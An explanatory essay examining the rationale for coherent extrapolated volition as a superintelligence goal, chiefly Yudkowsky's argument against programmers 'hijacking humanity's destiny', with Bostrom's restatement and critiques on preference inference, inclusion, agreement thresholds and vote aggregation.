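# Avoiding hijacking humanity's destiny: a rationale for coherent extrapolated volition

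## What would it mean for programmers to hijack humanity's destiny, and how is CEV meant to prevent it?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligence, an AI that thinks far better than any human. An AI with this goal would try to do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought better and had matured together. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay he wrote at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). One of his reasons, under the heading "Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind", is that the people who happen to program the first superintelligence have no right to determine everyone else's future according to their own values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated this reason in a broader discussion in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014).

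Both writers imagine a small team building a seed AI, a program that can improve its own design. The program improves itself until it is superintelligent and gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one project or AI determine the world's future. From then on the AI pursues whatever final goal its makers gave it, and nobody can change that goal. Bostrom writes on page 209 that the goal would determine what happens to the "cosmic endowment", roughly all the resources that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.

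The worry depends on this story being right. If several AIs with different makers shared power, or if people could still revise an AI's goal after its release, no team would be able to hijack humanity's destiny. The story also assumes a technical success that Yudkowsky thought unlikely and that only a very competent team could achieve. He considered it harder to design a goal system that does not wipe out humanity than to choose a good goal for it, and he expected careless builders to fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces long before they created a tyranny.

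Even if a team could install any goal it liked, Bostrom expects that writing the goal down directly would go badly (p. 210). No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even a team that bet correctly on hedonism, the view that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue, would still have to decide whether pains cancel pleasures and whether two exact copies of a brain state count as twice the pleasure. One wrong answer could be catastrophic. His alternative is indirect normativity, in which the team gives the AI a procedure for finding the right goal (p. 211). He supports it with a "principle of epistemic deference", under which people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion wherever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely than theirs to be true.

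CEV is Bostrom's main example of indirect normativity, but the case for indirect normativity is that programmers could be wrong about what to value. That doesn't explain why the procedure should start from everyone. Five programmers could use indirect normativity by telling an AI to work out what the five of them would want on reflection, and they would take over the future more effectively than if they had written their opinions down. Starting from everyone needs a separate justification, because the objection to hijacking is that the programmers aren't entitled to decide for everyone else.

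### What Fred asks for and what Fred wants

The procedure depends on Yudkowsky's distinction between a decision and a volition, which he illustrates with a man named Fred and two boxes, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's decision is for box A while his volition, in Yudkowsky's usage, is for box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has followed his instructions but hasn't helped him. Fred will be disappointed and wish he had chosen box B, as he would have if he had known where the diamond was.

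Few people would object to saying that Fred "really" wants box B, since the gap between the actual Fred and the better-informed one is so small. Yudkowsky then widens the gap by imagining Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and is asked what the code of a superintelligence should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Different histories might lead him to write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Even so, some of his present wishes are relevant. Fred does not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

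Yudkowsky names three ways such an extrapolation can weaken. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. Spread is unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. Fred's head also contains no finished record of his volition for an AI to look up, so somebody has to define a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, that takes facts about Fred's mind and produces an answer about what he would want. Calling a procedure an extrapolation of Fred's volition doesn't guarantee that it is one, since, as Yudkowsky points out, the same name could be given to a process that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and reads his wishes off the leaves.

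### The clauses of CEV

Yudkowsky defines CEV, in terms he calls poetic, as what humanity would wish under a series of conditions. The example of Fred and box B illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear.

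The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that a person disowns. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The phrase "had grown up farther together" rules out extrapolating each person in isolation. People change one another's minds, so the AI has to model them doing so. Bostrom takes the phrase to mean that people learn and improve themselves under suitable social conditions (p. 212).

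Two further clauses restrict when the AI may act. It acts only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", which Bostrom reads as requiring fairly confident prediction; elsewhere it leaves options open. It also acts only where wishes "cohere rather than interfere", which for Yudkowsky means that extrapolated wishes strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong and clear preference of 10%. Preventing a narrow outcome takes less agreement than steering everyone into one. Bostrom uses food as an example (p. 213). Cultures will go on preferring different dishes, but they can agree that meals should not be poisonous, so the AI could prevent poisoning without otherwise interfering with how people cook.

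The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people's wishes determine which of their desires count. If an alcoholic craves a drink but wishes he didn't, the craving could be left out. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the AI to rewrite or replace the procedure. For this reason Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic, the first procedure the AI runs to work out what humanity wants. The result might be a legislature, a different AI, or an orderly shutdown.

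Yudkowsky declared the essay "already obsolete" in its own text, two days after finishing the first version, because he had confused a procedure for starting off with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He moved the rules about coherence, or degrees of agreement, to the second category. He reasoned that humanity would find it too hard to move away from the programmers' first attempt if every change to the starting procedure needed a compromise among nearly everyone. He added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

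### Why the programmers should refer the question to everyone

Yudkowsky's argument about hijacking, on pages 17 to 20 of the essay, has roughly the following steps, which he does not number.

1. Somebody must choose the AI's starting point, and the choice will have a large effect on the human species.
2. The people who make the choice are ordinary people who do not deserve, in advance, "a vote larger than anyone else".
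3. A person in that job should act as they would wish another person to act in the same job.
4. What anyone would wish of another person in the job, and could persuade that person to do, is to base the AI on the extrapolated wishes of all humanity.
5. So the programmers should do that.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Yudkowsky defends with a deliberately hostile case. He imagines programmers from al-Qaeda who are brilliant, cautious and sincerely afraid of ruining the future of Islam. They ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. One suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and implement what he finds there, but another replies that he would never take that advice. They need advice general enough to save someone from errors he does not know he is making, and they could persuade him to follow it by pointing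 out that he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to distrust his present self, to extrapolate a wiser one, and to include the whole world, since they could not persuade him to include only Islam. Yudkowsky then follows the same advice himself.

An obvious objection is that people disagree about fairness as much as about anything else. Yudkowsky gives the example of Dennis, who says it is fair for him to own the world outright and regards CEV as unfair to him. Yudkowsky replies that whoever raises this objection may advise the programmers, but may not advise them to hand the world to the adviser, and that he will delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it. Even a thoroughly selfish adviser then has no reason to recommend that the programmers listen to Dennis.

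This shows that nobody else has grounds to support Dennis's demand for the world. It does not refute Dennis, who can go on demanding it, but an argument probably can't do more with someone like that. Deleting names, however, removes only the crudest kind of self-dealing. A commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which sets out Yudkowsky's later account, lists several rules that contain no names. One gives equal weight to every living person, another to every human who has ever lived, and a third weights people by their current influence in the world. A rich person could plausibly recommend the third. The al-Qaeda case adds a stricter requirement, that one's opponents could accept the advice, and weighting by influence would have trouble meeting it among the poor. But more than one rule still meets that requirement. The argument therefore makes a good case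 against programmers who write in their own creed, but a weaker one for CEV in particular.

Bostrom starts from the programmers' situation rather than from whether they deserve their power. On page 214 he calls their power over the cosmic endowment a "hideous responsibility for any mortal to shoulder". They cannot avoid this responsibility, because every choice open to them, including abandoning the project, would have consequences on the scale of world history. But they can share it by building an AI that carries out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition rather than their own volition or their favourite moral theory. In doing so, they "distribute their influence over the future to all of humanity".

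Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree about what it means for the programmers to abandon the project. Yudkowsky holds that they can always say no until the AI is irrevocably in motion, and that refusing leaves humanity no worse off than before. Bostrom sees refusal as one more momentous choice. He is right about the consequences, since a worse team may build the AI instead, but it does not follow that the team that stops has imposed anything on anyone.

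Bostrom gives a further argument (p. 217) that does not depend on the programmers being fallible or undeserving. He considers a sponsor who claims to own the outcome because the sponsor paid for the AI. He calls this claim "probably false" and says one could object that a project launching the first successful seed AI exposes the rest of humanity to an enormous risk without asking. Those people would be owed so much compensation that the project could provide it only by giving everybody a stake in the benefits if things turn out well.

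This is the most legalistic of the arguments and in some ways the strongest, because it would apply even if the programmers were saints. But it shows only that they owe everyone else compensation, which need not include a say in decisions. A benevolent dictator could share the benefits by making everyone fantastically rich and still decide everything. To support CEV, the argument needs two more premises: that people lose some control over their future when someone else gambles with it, and that only control can make up for that loss. Bostrom's wording is compatible with these premises but doesn't state them.

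### Large effects, private ends and missing authority

"Hijacking" could refer to how much the programmers affect the future, the direction in which they push it, or their lack of authority to decide it. CEV might do well on one of these and badly on another.

Having a huge effect on humanity's destiny is not enough to count as hijacking it. Yudkowsky concedes on pages 17 and 18 that the programmers' choices may have such an effect, but adds that a bird chirping outside their window may have one too. He also says he began thinking about volition after reading Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, and invites readers to blame Egan for the next billion years. Neither the bird nor Egan has hijacked anything. Unlike them, however, programmers can foresee some of their effects and choose among them. Yudkowsky admits this as well: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

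Steering toward one's own ends is more serious, and it does not require selfishness. Arbital's example is a programmer who thinks volcano lairs are neat and has the AI give one to every person on Earth. The programmer gains nothing, but still overrides everyone who does not want one. Yudkowsky's strictest rule for programmers is aimed at this kind of conduct: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not" (page 27 of the essay). Programmers may halt a CEV before its final launch, but they may not adjust one that is running.

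A sceptic can answer that a programmer who chooses CEV is also steering humanity, toward a world that suits people who value fairness. In Arbital's version of this objection, the sceptic concludes that since everything you do originates in yourself, you might as well become God-Emperor of the Universe. Yudkowsky replies, in a comment under the LessWrong post *What I Think, If Not Why*, that someone who voluntarily cuts a pie into three shares has shown that they value fairness, but is still not on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie. That seems right. Everyone has to act on their own values, and doing so becomes objectionable steering when they use those values to decide what other people get, regardless of what those people want.

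The pie example does not address authority, because nobody in it asks who appointed the person cutting the pie. If a man takes over a stranger's affairs without being asked, the stranger can object that this was not the man's decision to make, even if the man runs them exactly as the stranger would wish, takes nothing for himself and pursues no project of his own. Applied to humanity, this is an objection to value imposition, which means subjecting people to values they have not accepted and cannot contest. Yudkowsky takes the objection seriously. He writes on page 15 that he never thought he had "the wisdom or authority" to lay down commandments for an AI or for humanity, and that whoever programs the first superintelligence has "no special moral privileges". Extrapolation could make up for a lack of wisdom, since the AI would be working from better-informed and more thoughtful versions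 of people. But authority ordinarily comes from the people over whom someone exercises it, and a programmer does not acquire it by predicting them well.

### When CEV would apply

In 2004 Yudkowsky presented CEV as the goal for the first superintelligence, but he no longer does. The Arbital page describes it as the ideal target for builders who are extremely confident they can align an AI with a very complicated goal, and as something a project might agree on for its second AI. The first should be a Task AGI, a general AI that carries out limited jobs, because an AI pursuing CEV would have an open-ended mission with no supervisor, the goal refers back to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" is hard to specify. In *AGI Ruin*, a MIRI essay last updated in May 2025, Yudkowsky calls CEV unworkable for a first try because what the AI would have to learn is "too weird and complicated" to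 teach without practice. He thinks the main alternative, an AI that accepts correction, looks unworkable as well. In a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023, he doubts that humans of ordinary intelligence should attempt CEV at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

Yudkowsky still thinks humanity should build superintelligence someday, as he and Nate Soares write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. So somebody will eventually have to decide what that superintelligence is for.

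The change of schedule affects the argument about hijacking. Under the 2004 plan, the team would first have used its great power to refer the question to humanity. Under the later plan, the team first uses that power for a task it picks itself, which has to be large enough to get the world out of immediate danger. CEV then becomes a promise about what happens next. Arbital suggests setting up commitments or checks and balances in advance, so that whoever builds the later AI still works on CEV. Until then, a few people would hold close to decisive power, and the only protection against hijacking would be their word and whatever checks the rest of the world had managed to put in place.

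## What other reasons are given for CEV, and do they support this one?

Yudkowsky gave seven reasons for CEV in 2004. In shortened form, they are:

1. to defend humans, their future and the best in human nature;
2. to allow for moral growth;
3. to spare humankind from forever wishing that the programmers had done something else;
4. to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny;
5. to avoid giving people today a motive to fight over the initial dynamic;
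6. to keep humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny";
7. to help people.

On pages 213 to 216 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats three of these reasons (defending humans, avoiding regret and helping people) as versions of one practical point, that an AI should be humane and helpful but explicit rules for making it so would very likely have unintended consequences. He discusses the other four (moral growth, hijacking, conflict and humanity's control) as separate requirements for a good solution. Most of the reasons other than hijacking don't settle whose wishes the AI should start from.

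### Values left off the list

The practical argument is mainly that programmers would leave out much of what people value. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who write ten commandments into an AI. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a utility function (a formula that scores how good each outcome is) could represent what people care about by adding up hundreds of drives, numbered U1 to U245. The commandments would at best be rough copies of the first ten. The AI would give the other 235 no weight and would sacrifice any of them for a small gain on the ten. His example comes from the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from danger and distress but leave them no liberty.

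He thinks real proposals would do worse. People usually want to give the AI ten moral statements, but a human listener uses emotions the AI would lack to understand such statements. A longer list would not help much. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves begins with life, consciousness and health and runs to dozens of items. According to the Arbital page on CEV, it is still incomplete, and the only way to complete it is to analyse human minds.

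Since nobody could change the AI's goal later, humanity would have to live with the consequences of anything its makers forgot. Yudkowsky complains that other proposals of the time had no "escape clause". CEV needs no separate one, because its goal already requires the AI to do something else if people would object on reflection to what it is doing.

Like the rest of the case for indirect normativity, this argument doesn't settle whose values the AI should start from. If people's drives are very similar, the AI could learn them from a single person. If they differ, starting from one person would leave out things that other people value, but that omission matters only to someone who already thinks those people should count.

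### Moral growth and moral drift

Even a complete list of today's values would preserve today's mistakes. Yudkowsky notes that racial segregation on American buses ended within living memory, and wonders which of today's ordinary practices will look as bad later. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. The Arbital page gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle.

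Calling such changes growth assumes they were improvements. Suppose one society moves from moral code A to moral code B while another moves from B to A. Each will judge its past by its present code and conclude it has made progress. If moral change is only drift of this kind, an AI that carried it forward would replace what people care about with something arbitrary.

CEV's defenders agree that drift in values should not count. The Arbital page therefore rejects simply predicting what people will believe in a thousand years, because the AI's own actions would affect the answer, and because people left to themselves might by then have blissed themselves out in a botched attempt to modify their brains. A change of values should count only if it would come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. For example, it would count if someone gave up revenge on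 the Capulets after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations, but not if they gave it up because it had gone out of fashion.

The test removes a lot of drift but probably not all of it. The order in which people hear good arguments may affect what they conclude. Better self-knowledge also brings more self-control, and the page concedes that somebody must then decide which parts of a person should control the others. The 2004 definition also has people growing up together, which allows social influence, one of the main sources of drift. Yudkowsky included this because company can make people nicer, and he suggested that the extrapolation might ignore influences like trash television.

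A forum comment, *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, defends the opposite policy. It argues that people's actual present values should guide an AI in choosing which future values to steer toward, because the AI may be wrong about people's future values and its actions will influence them anyway. The writer admits that this has "lots of downsides". The two policies differ less than they seem to, because most people already want to correct their mistakes, and an AI guided by their present values would have to help them do so.

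Moral growth is a reason for programmers not to install their own present values in an AI, but it is equally a reason not to install anyone else's, and it could even favour an elite. If the aim is to find the wisest conclusions humanity could reach, the AI might do better to begin with the wisest people. Samantha Atkins, whose questions Yudkowsky answers in the essay, suggested that a rare individual's vision might be a better goal than the collective one. He replied that programmers who defined wisdom themselves and used the definition to pick leaders would be taking over the world "by proxy". He added that if even the best people need extrapolating, the AI might as well extrapolate everyone. His first reply repeats the hijacking argument. The second shows that an AI could manage without an elite, but not that an elite would do worse.

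### Giving rivals less to fight over

The argument about conflict applies before the AI exists. If whoever builds the first superintelligence will impose their own values, everyone else has a motive to race or sabotage them. Bostrom adds that such conflict would hinder cooperation on safety.

Yudkowsky introduced his al-Qaeda programmers, who follow the advice they would give an infidel, to show how enemies might escape this situation. The programmers agree to include the whole world, but only a quarter of it is Muslim. So they would also advise extrapolating people a fairly long way, far enough, they think, for everybody to see the light of Islam. Yudkowsky suspects that everybody might end up an atheist, but he can accept the same procedure. He asks whether cautious AI projects that wanted to avoid conflict would have anything left to fight over. He says he doesn't know, and that as long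 as neither side knows, both can agree not to care.

Bostrom imagines a debate between a member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Each might see the other's utopia as a dystopia, and neither would be pleased with a compromise under which girls went to school only up to ninth grade. But both can support CEV in the hope of winning completely. The Taliban member is convinced that his religion is true and that there are good grounds for believing it, so he can expect people to accept it once they are less biased and have spent more time studying scripture. The Humanist expects the same people to arrive at humanism.

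The Arbital page compares this to a dispute between two scientists. Millikan thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it is a million times lighter. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and a figure in between would satisfy neither. They could still agree to give the AI sound rules for weighing evidence and let it work out the mass.

However, an electron has only one mass to discover, whereas two people may be asking different moral questions. The page concedes this but points out that Alice would have trouble persuading Carol to support an AI that follows only Alice. Carol would need to think that Alice's extrapolated wishes were closer to her own than Bob's were, and they could then more easily agree to extrapolate everyone. That makes extrapolating everyone a Schelling point, an option people settle on because it stands out. The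 political theorist Jon Elster made a similar point about majority rule in a 1994 essay quoted by Econlib. He argued that when the rich, the educated, the nobility and many other groups all claim to be superior, counting heads is the only peaceful solution that can emerge.

Agreements of this kind rely on the parties not knowing the outcome. The Taliban member and the Humanist can't both be right about where reflection leads, and whoever is wrong will have given up a chance to fight and gained nothing. According to the Arbital page, people will agree more easily while the AI has no answer yet, or if it doesn't reveal one. Yudkowsky jokingly makes a similar point about random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start off some computer programs. One seed might make you ruler of Australia, but nobody knows which, so he sees little point in fighting over them. Not knowing the outcome also won't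 win over a believer who thinks that God's law binds people whatever they would conclude on reflection.

Sceptics also doubt that CEV would reconcile anyone who was likely to fight. They argue that people willing to honour everyone's wishes would not go to war over the AI anyway, and that people unwilling to do so have no reason to choose CEV. This argument leaves out people who would cooperate if they expected others to, and there may be many of them. A well-known proposal helps such people because each can name it as something they would accept.

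Rivals also need a reason to trust one another, and CEV does not provide one. A government that promised to run CEV could build something else once it was ahead. If it let its rivals inspect the code, they might be unable to tell a faithful extrapolation from one that favoured its builders. Even an honest team could make a mistake. A few strong rivals could also agree to extrapolate only one another's volition and leave out everyone too weak to stop them.

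The essay *CEV*, which criticises the proposal on utilitarian grounds, concludes that CEV will almost certainly never be implemented, because power politics, economics and Darwinian selection determine what happens in the world. That may be too pessimistic about agreements in general, since hostile states have signed and kept arms treaties. But those treaties relied on inspections and the threat that the other side would rearm. A state that cheated on a CEV agreement might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and then nobody could retaliate.

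### What humanity would be in charge of

Bostrom thinks people might resent a superintelligence that managed their affairs in detail, even a perfectly benevolent one. They might prefer to make their own mistakes and have the AI step in only when things went catastrophically wrong. CEV allows for this because the initial dynamic can replace itself. If humanity's extrapolated volition favoured a democratic world government, the AI could help set one up and otherwise stay out of sight. If it favoured giving each person resources to use as they pleased, the AI could act like a law of nature that prevents theft and assault, and do nothing else.

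Yudkowsky expects humanity to want something limited, which he calls "emergency first aid", followed by a gradual change to direct voting. The extrapolation already takes people's actual decisions into account, but the AI may overrule a decision that would predictably horrify them later. As people grow wiser, their decisions come closer to their volitions, until their votes decide the outcome. He also argues that the AI should not begin by giving each person their own wish, because people who started in private domains would have no way to redesign the rules between them, whereas a shared collective procedure would let them decide to split up into private domains later.

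The ban on hijacking limits what the programmers may do, while keeping humankind in charge limits what the AI may do, so a team could respect one limit and break the other. If programmers built a permanent AI guardian because most of humanity had voted for it, they would not be imposing their own choice, but humanity would no longer govern itself. If they instead wrote a world constitution and built an AI that only enforced it, people would still run their own affairs, but under rules that only the programmers had chosen.

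CEV does not guarantee that people will remain in charge, because their extrapolated volition might favour a paternalistic AI, which the procedure would then create. Atkins objected that any such AI would be an "alien 'gift'" from outside humanity, and asked why humanity should not improve itself instead. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers and their donors are human and intended to fix humanity's problems, so he would call this humanity solving its own problems. This answer is awkward for him because it treats the programmers' intentions as humanity's own, while he objects to hijacking on the grounds that the programmers are not entitled to act for humanity.

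### Equal weight and powerful people

Fairness seems to require that everyone's wishes count equally, but preventing conflict may require that some people's count for more. The commenter on the Arbital page who listed rival ways of weighting people argues that if the purpose is to stop people from fighting over the AI, the natural approach is to give each of them enough influence to have no reason to defect. Equal weight would take away most of the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, who are the people best placed to cause trouble. The commenter also imagines becoming dictator of the world and trying not to be a jerk about it. People would have justified complaints whether the dictator divided all resources equally or left them where they are.

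One reply is that superintelligence will create so much wealth that nobody will need to care about their share. The commenter accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the world beyond their own lives, and those wishes compete for resources no matter how plentiful resources are.

A government might give itself a 30% chance of building the first superintelligence. If its leaders mainly want to live well, they should prefer an equal share of the cosmic endowment to a gamble, because an equal share is already far more than they could use. If they only want the whole future to follow their ideology, racing gives them a 30% chance of that, so they should accept CEV only if they think humanity's extrapolated wishes are more than 30% likely to match it. That threshold falls to 15% if racing also carries a 50% risk that everyone loses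 control of the AI and cooperating carries none. Leaders might therefore settle for equal weight if they are confident of their beliefs or afraid of the race, but otherwise they will probably hold out for more.

A reply to the comment, offered with doubt that it would satisfy the commenter, refers to later additions to the Arbital page, including one about whom to extrapolate. There the page gives some weight to power, leaving out the dead partly because they cannot object: the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". But it includes small children and uncontacted tribes, who are in no position to object either. The first reason given is fairness, since it would be jerkish to ignore living people for being powerless.

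A bargain that gave powerful people more weight might well be more peaceful. But it would also let a few companies and governments divide up everyone else's future among themselves, which would still be hijacking, just by more people. So programmers who object to hijacking can't let the need for peace decide how much each person counts. Equal weight does have one practical advantage in the bargaining, since giving one group extra influence gives every other group an argument for getting some too.

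## Do the programmers still decide the outcome by designing the procedure?

Yudkowsky concedes that programmers who hand the decision to humanity have still made a decision, but he argues that they choose only the structure of the procedure. They would pick mathematical frameworks, optimisation targets and training exercises, and nothing in the first program would mention Democrats, Republicans or who gets Alsace-Lorraine.

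The risk researcher Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that designers can separate structure from content. He considers AIs that act on society's combined ethical views, including one that follows CEV, and argues that society has no single combined view for them to find. The result depends on whose views the AI counts, how it identifies them and how it combines them. Designers can't leave these questions to the AI, because it needs the answers before it can work out what society thinks. Bostrom concedes a similar point in *Superintelligence*, where he describes CEV as a bare outline that designers could fill in in different ways.

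### What counts as wanting something

Before an AI can extrapolate Fred's wishes, it has to identify them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that his behaviour alone is not enough for this. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which scores how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour. When Fred asks for box A, he may want the diamond and have guessed wrong. He may reason perfectly and want box A for its own sake. Or he may always do the opposite of what would satisfy him, and want box A least of all. Watching him for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

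When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that the rule favours silly answers. "Fred wants to do exactly what he does" and "Fred wants nothing and just acts this way" each take little more than a description of his behaviour. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation would be longer, because it also has to state how strongly each of his biases distorts each of his choices. They also show that every sensible explanation has a rival of about the same length in which Fred's values and his reasoning are both reversed. An AI that acted on the rival would try to give him the opposite of what he wants.

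Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Somebody has to choose these assumptions because observation can't supply them, but the choice need not be arbitrary. People often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they already share some assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI learn the rest from data, and they cite an early attempt that starts by treating people as roughly rational and then adjusts for their systematic mistakes. They also cite evidence that people's judgements differ. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

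The proof does not cover an AI with a complete readout of Fred's brain, which the AI in Yudkowsky's proposal might have. A scan could rule out many silly explanations, but it would not show which of Fred's impulses are his real wishes and which are errors. When Fred plans to kill Steve, Yudkowsky sides with Fred's principles over his hatred because Fred himself would. This is a sensible normative assumption, but the programmers would have to make it.

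Different ways of measuring wishes can also give very different answers. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The estimated discount rates run from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all. Much of this variation seems to come from the methods. Extrapolation should remove some of the variation, since people who thought longer might notice their inconsistencies. But Baum points out that designers must also decide how long people reflect, whether they do it alone or together, and how to handle any contradictions that remain.

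Yudkowsky knows that an AI needs some starting definition of "wiser" before it can work out what a person would mean by wisdom if he were wiser. It could begin with what he would mean if he knew more and thought faster, let that improved version of him choose a definition, and repeat. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind which one humanity gets, as long as it makes for a nice place to live. That is a reasonable attitude towards people's happiness, but it doesn't show that the programmers have left the choice to humanity.

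### Whose wishes the AI starts from

Yudkowsky would begin with all living humans and let them decide whether to admit chimpanzees. Baum mentions the precedent of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. This shows that a limited electorate can extend the vote to others, but also that the people it excludes have to wait until it does.

Bostrom worries that some of those left out would never be included. If the AI acts only where nearly everyone agrees, a few ungenerous people could block protection for animals or for digital minds, meaning conscious minds that run on computers. Advocates of a variant called sentientist CEV would therefore have the AI consider the interests of all beings that can feel from the start. They compare the standard version to a CEV of men only. Men might decide on reflection to care about women as much as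 about themselves, but few people would ask women to rely on that. Animals have even less reason to rely on humans, who keep huge numbers of them in factory farms. Far more beings could also be affected if a future civilisation spread wildlife to other planets or ran simulations full of conscious minds.

Arbital gives three replies to the suggestion that CEV should include all mammals. Including them could be an irreversible mistake, whereas people's extrapolated wishes could later correct the mistake of leaving them out. Animals' own extrapolated wishes might also be horrifying. But Arbital concedes that both replies would equally justify a CEV of the project's contributors alone, who could decide later to include everyone else and might find everyone else's wishes horrifying. It therefore relies mostly on the third reply, which is about fairness between people. Programmers have no particular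 reason to favour someone who wants animals protected over someone who doesn't, so the person who wants this should have to use some of their own influence to get it. A small but determined group should succeed, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once superintelligence had arrived.

The fairness reply works only if the AI lets a few people's strong wishes outweigh many people's weak ones. The same determined group would fail under a rule that required near-unanimity before the AI did anything. So how much harm the programmers do by leaving animals out depends partly on another rule they choose.

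Including digital minds creates a different problem because people can copy them. If every copy had an equal say, whoever made the most copies would control the result. Baum thinks excluding them for this reason would arguably be unjust, and compares it to apartheid, under which a white minority disenfranchised the majority. Counting only living humans also has dangers. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of later work by Baum, warns that people who wanted to bias such an AI might try to change the population through fertility policy or even genocide.

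### How much agreement is enough

The AI needs a threshold for agreement before it can work out what humanity agrees on, so CEV cannot supply the threshold for its first run. If the programmers set it too high, a small minority who think death is good for people could stop the AI from curing ageing. If they set it too low, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1%.

Arbital's answer, like Bostrom's in his example of the meals, is that the AI should leave alone whatever people disagree about. This works for food because everyone can choose their own. But if the AI does nothing about ageing, people go on dying, which is what one side wanted. Programmers who require broad agreement before the AI acts therefore favour people who are content with how things are.

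The threshold would matter less if people's wishes converged, but several critics doubt that they would. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, argues that extrapolation yields many possible futures, and that no single collective volition need hold across all of them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, object that CEV treats every moral disagreement as some kind of misunderstanding. In their view, laws, courts and legislatures hold societies together by managing conflict, even though the members never agree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, add that some real disagreements persist even when people get more education, information and time to think.

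Some of this criticism does not apply to CEV. Yudkowsky thinks it "quite unlikely" that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to discover. He also says that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should fail safely rather than force an answer. Leibo and colleagues read his story about al-Qaeda programmers as one in which enemies discover that they share a single volition, but in the essay the enemies agree only on a procedure, which the programmers still expect to lead to Islam. Evidence about educated people is also a poor guide to people who know everything a superintelligence knows. Still, CEV needs enough agreement to do something useful, and its defenders have given only suggestive reasons to expect that much agreement.

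One of Yudkowsky's reasons for hope is that hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other pull in opposite directions, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, pull in the same one. Hatreds do cancel when the two sides are evenly matched, but if most of the world despises a small group, the hatred adds up too. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) gives a simpler reason, which is that two people who each want an apple have nothing to disagree about if there are two apples. A superintelligence could presumably supply plenty of apples, but that won't help if one person wants the other to go without.

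### Combining wishes that conflict

Even a simple vote can leave the result to whoever designs it. Baum gives the standard example, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Three people rank three options from best to worst, the first as ABC, the second as BCA, and the third as CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If an AI compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, any of the options can win, depending on which pair it compares first.

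Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could break the tie by weighing how strongly people feel, but its designers would then need a common scale for different people's feelings. Baum notes that some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. Treating those values as infinitely strong can cause a deadlock when two of them conflict, while capping their strength misrepresents the people who hold them.

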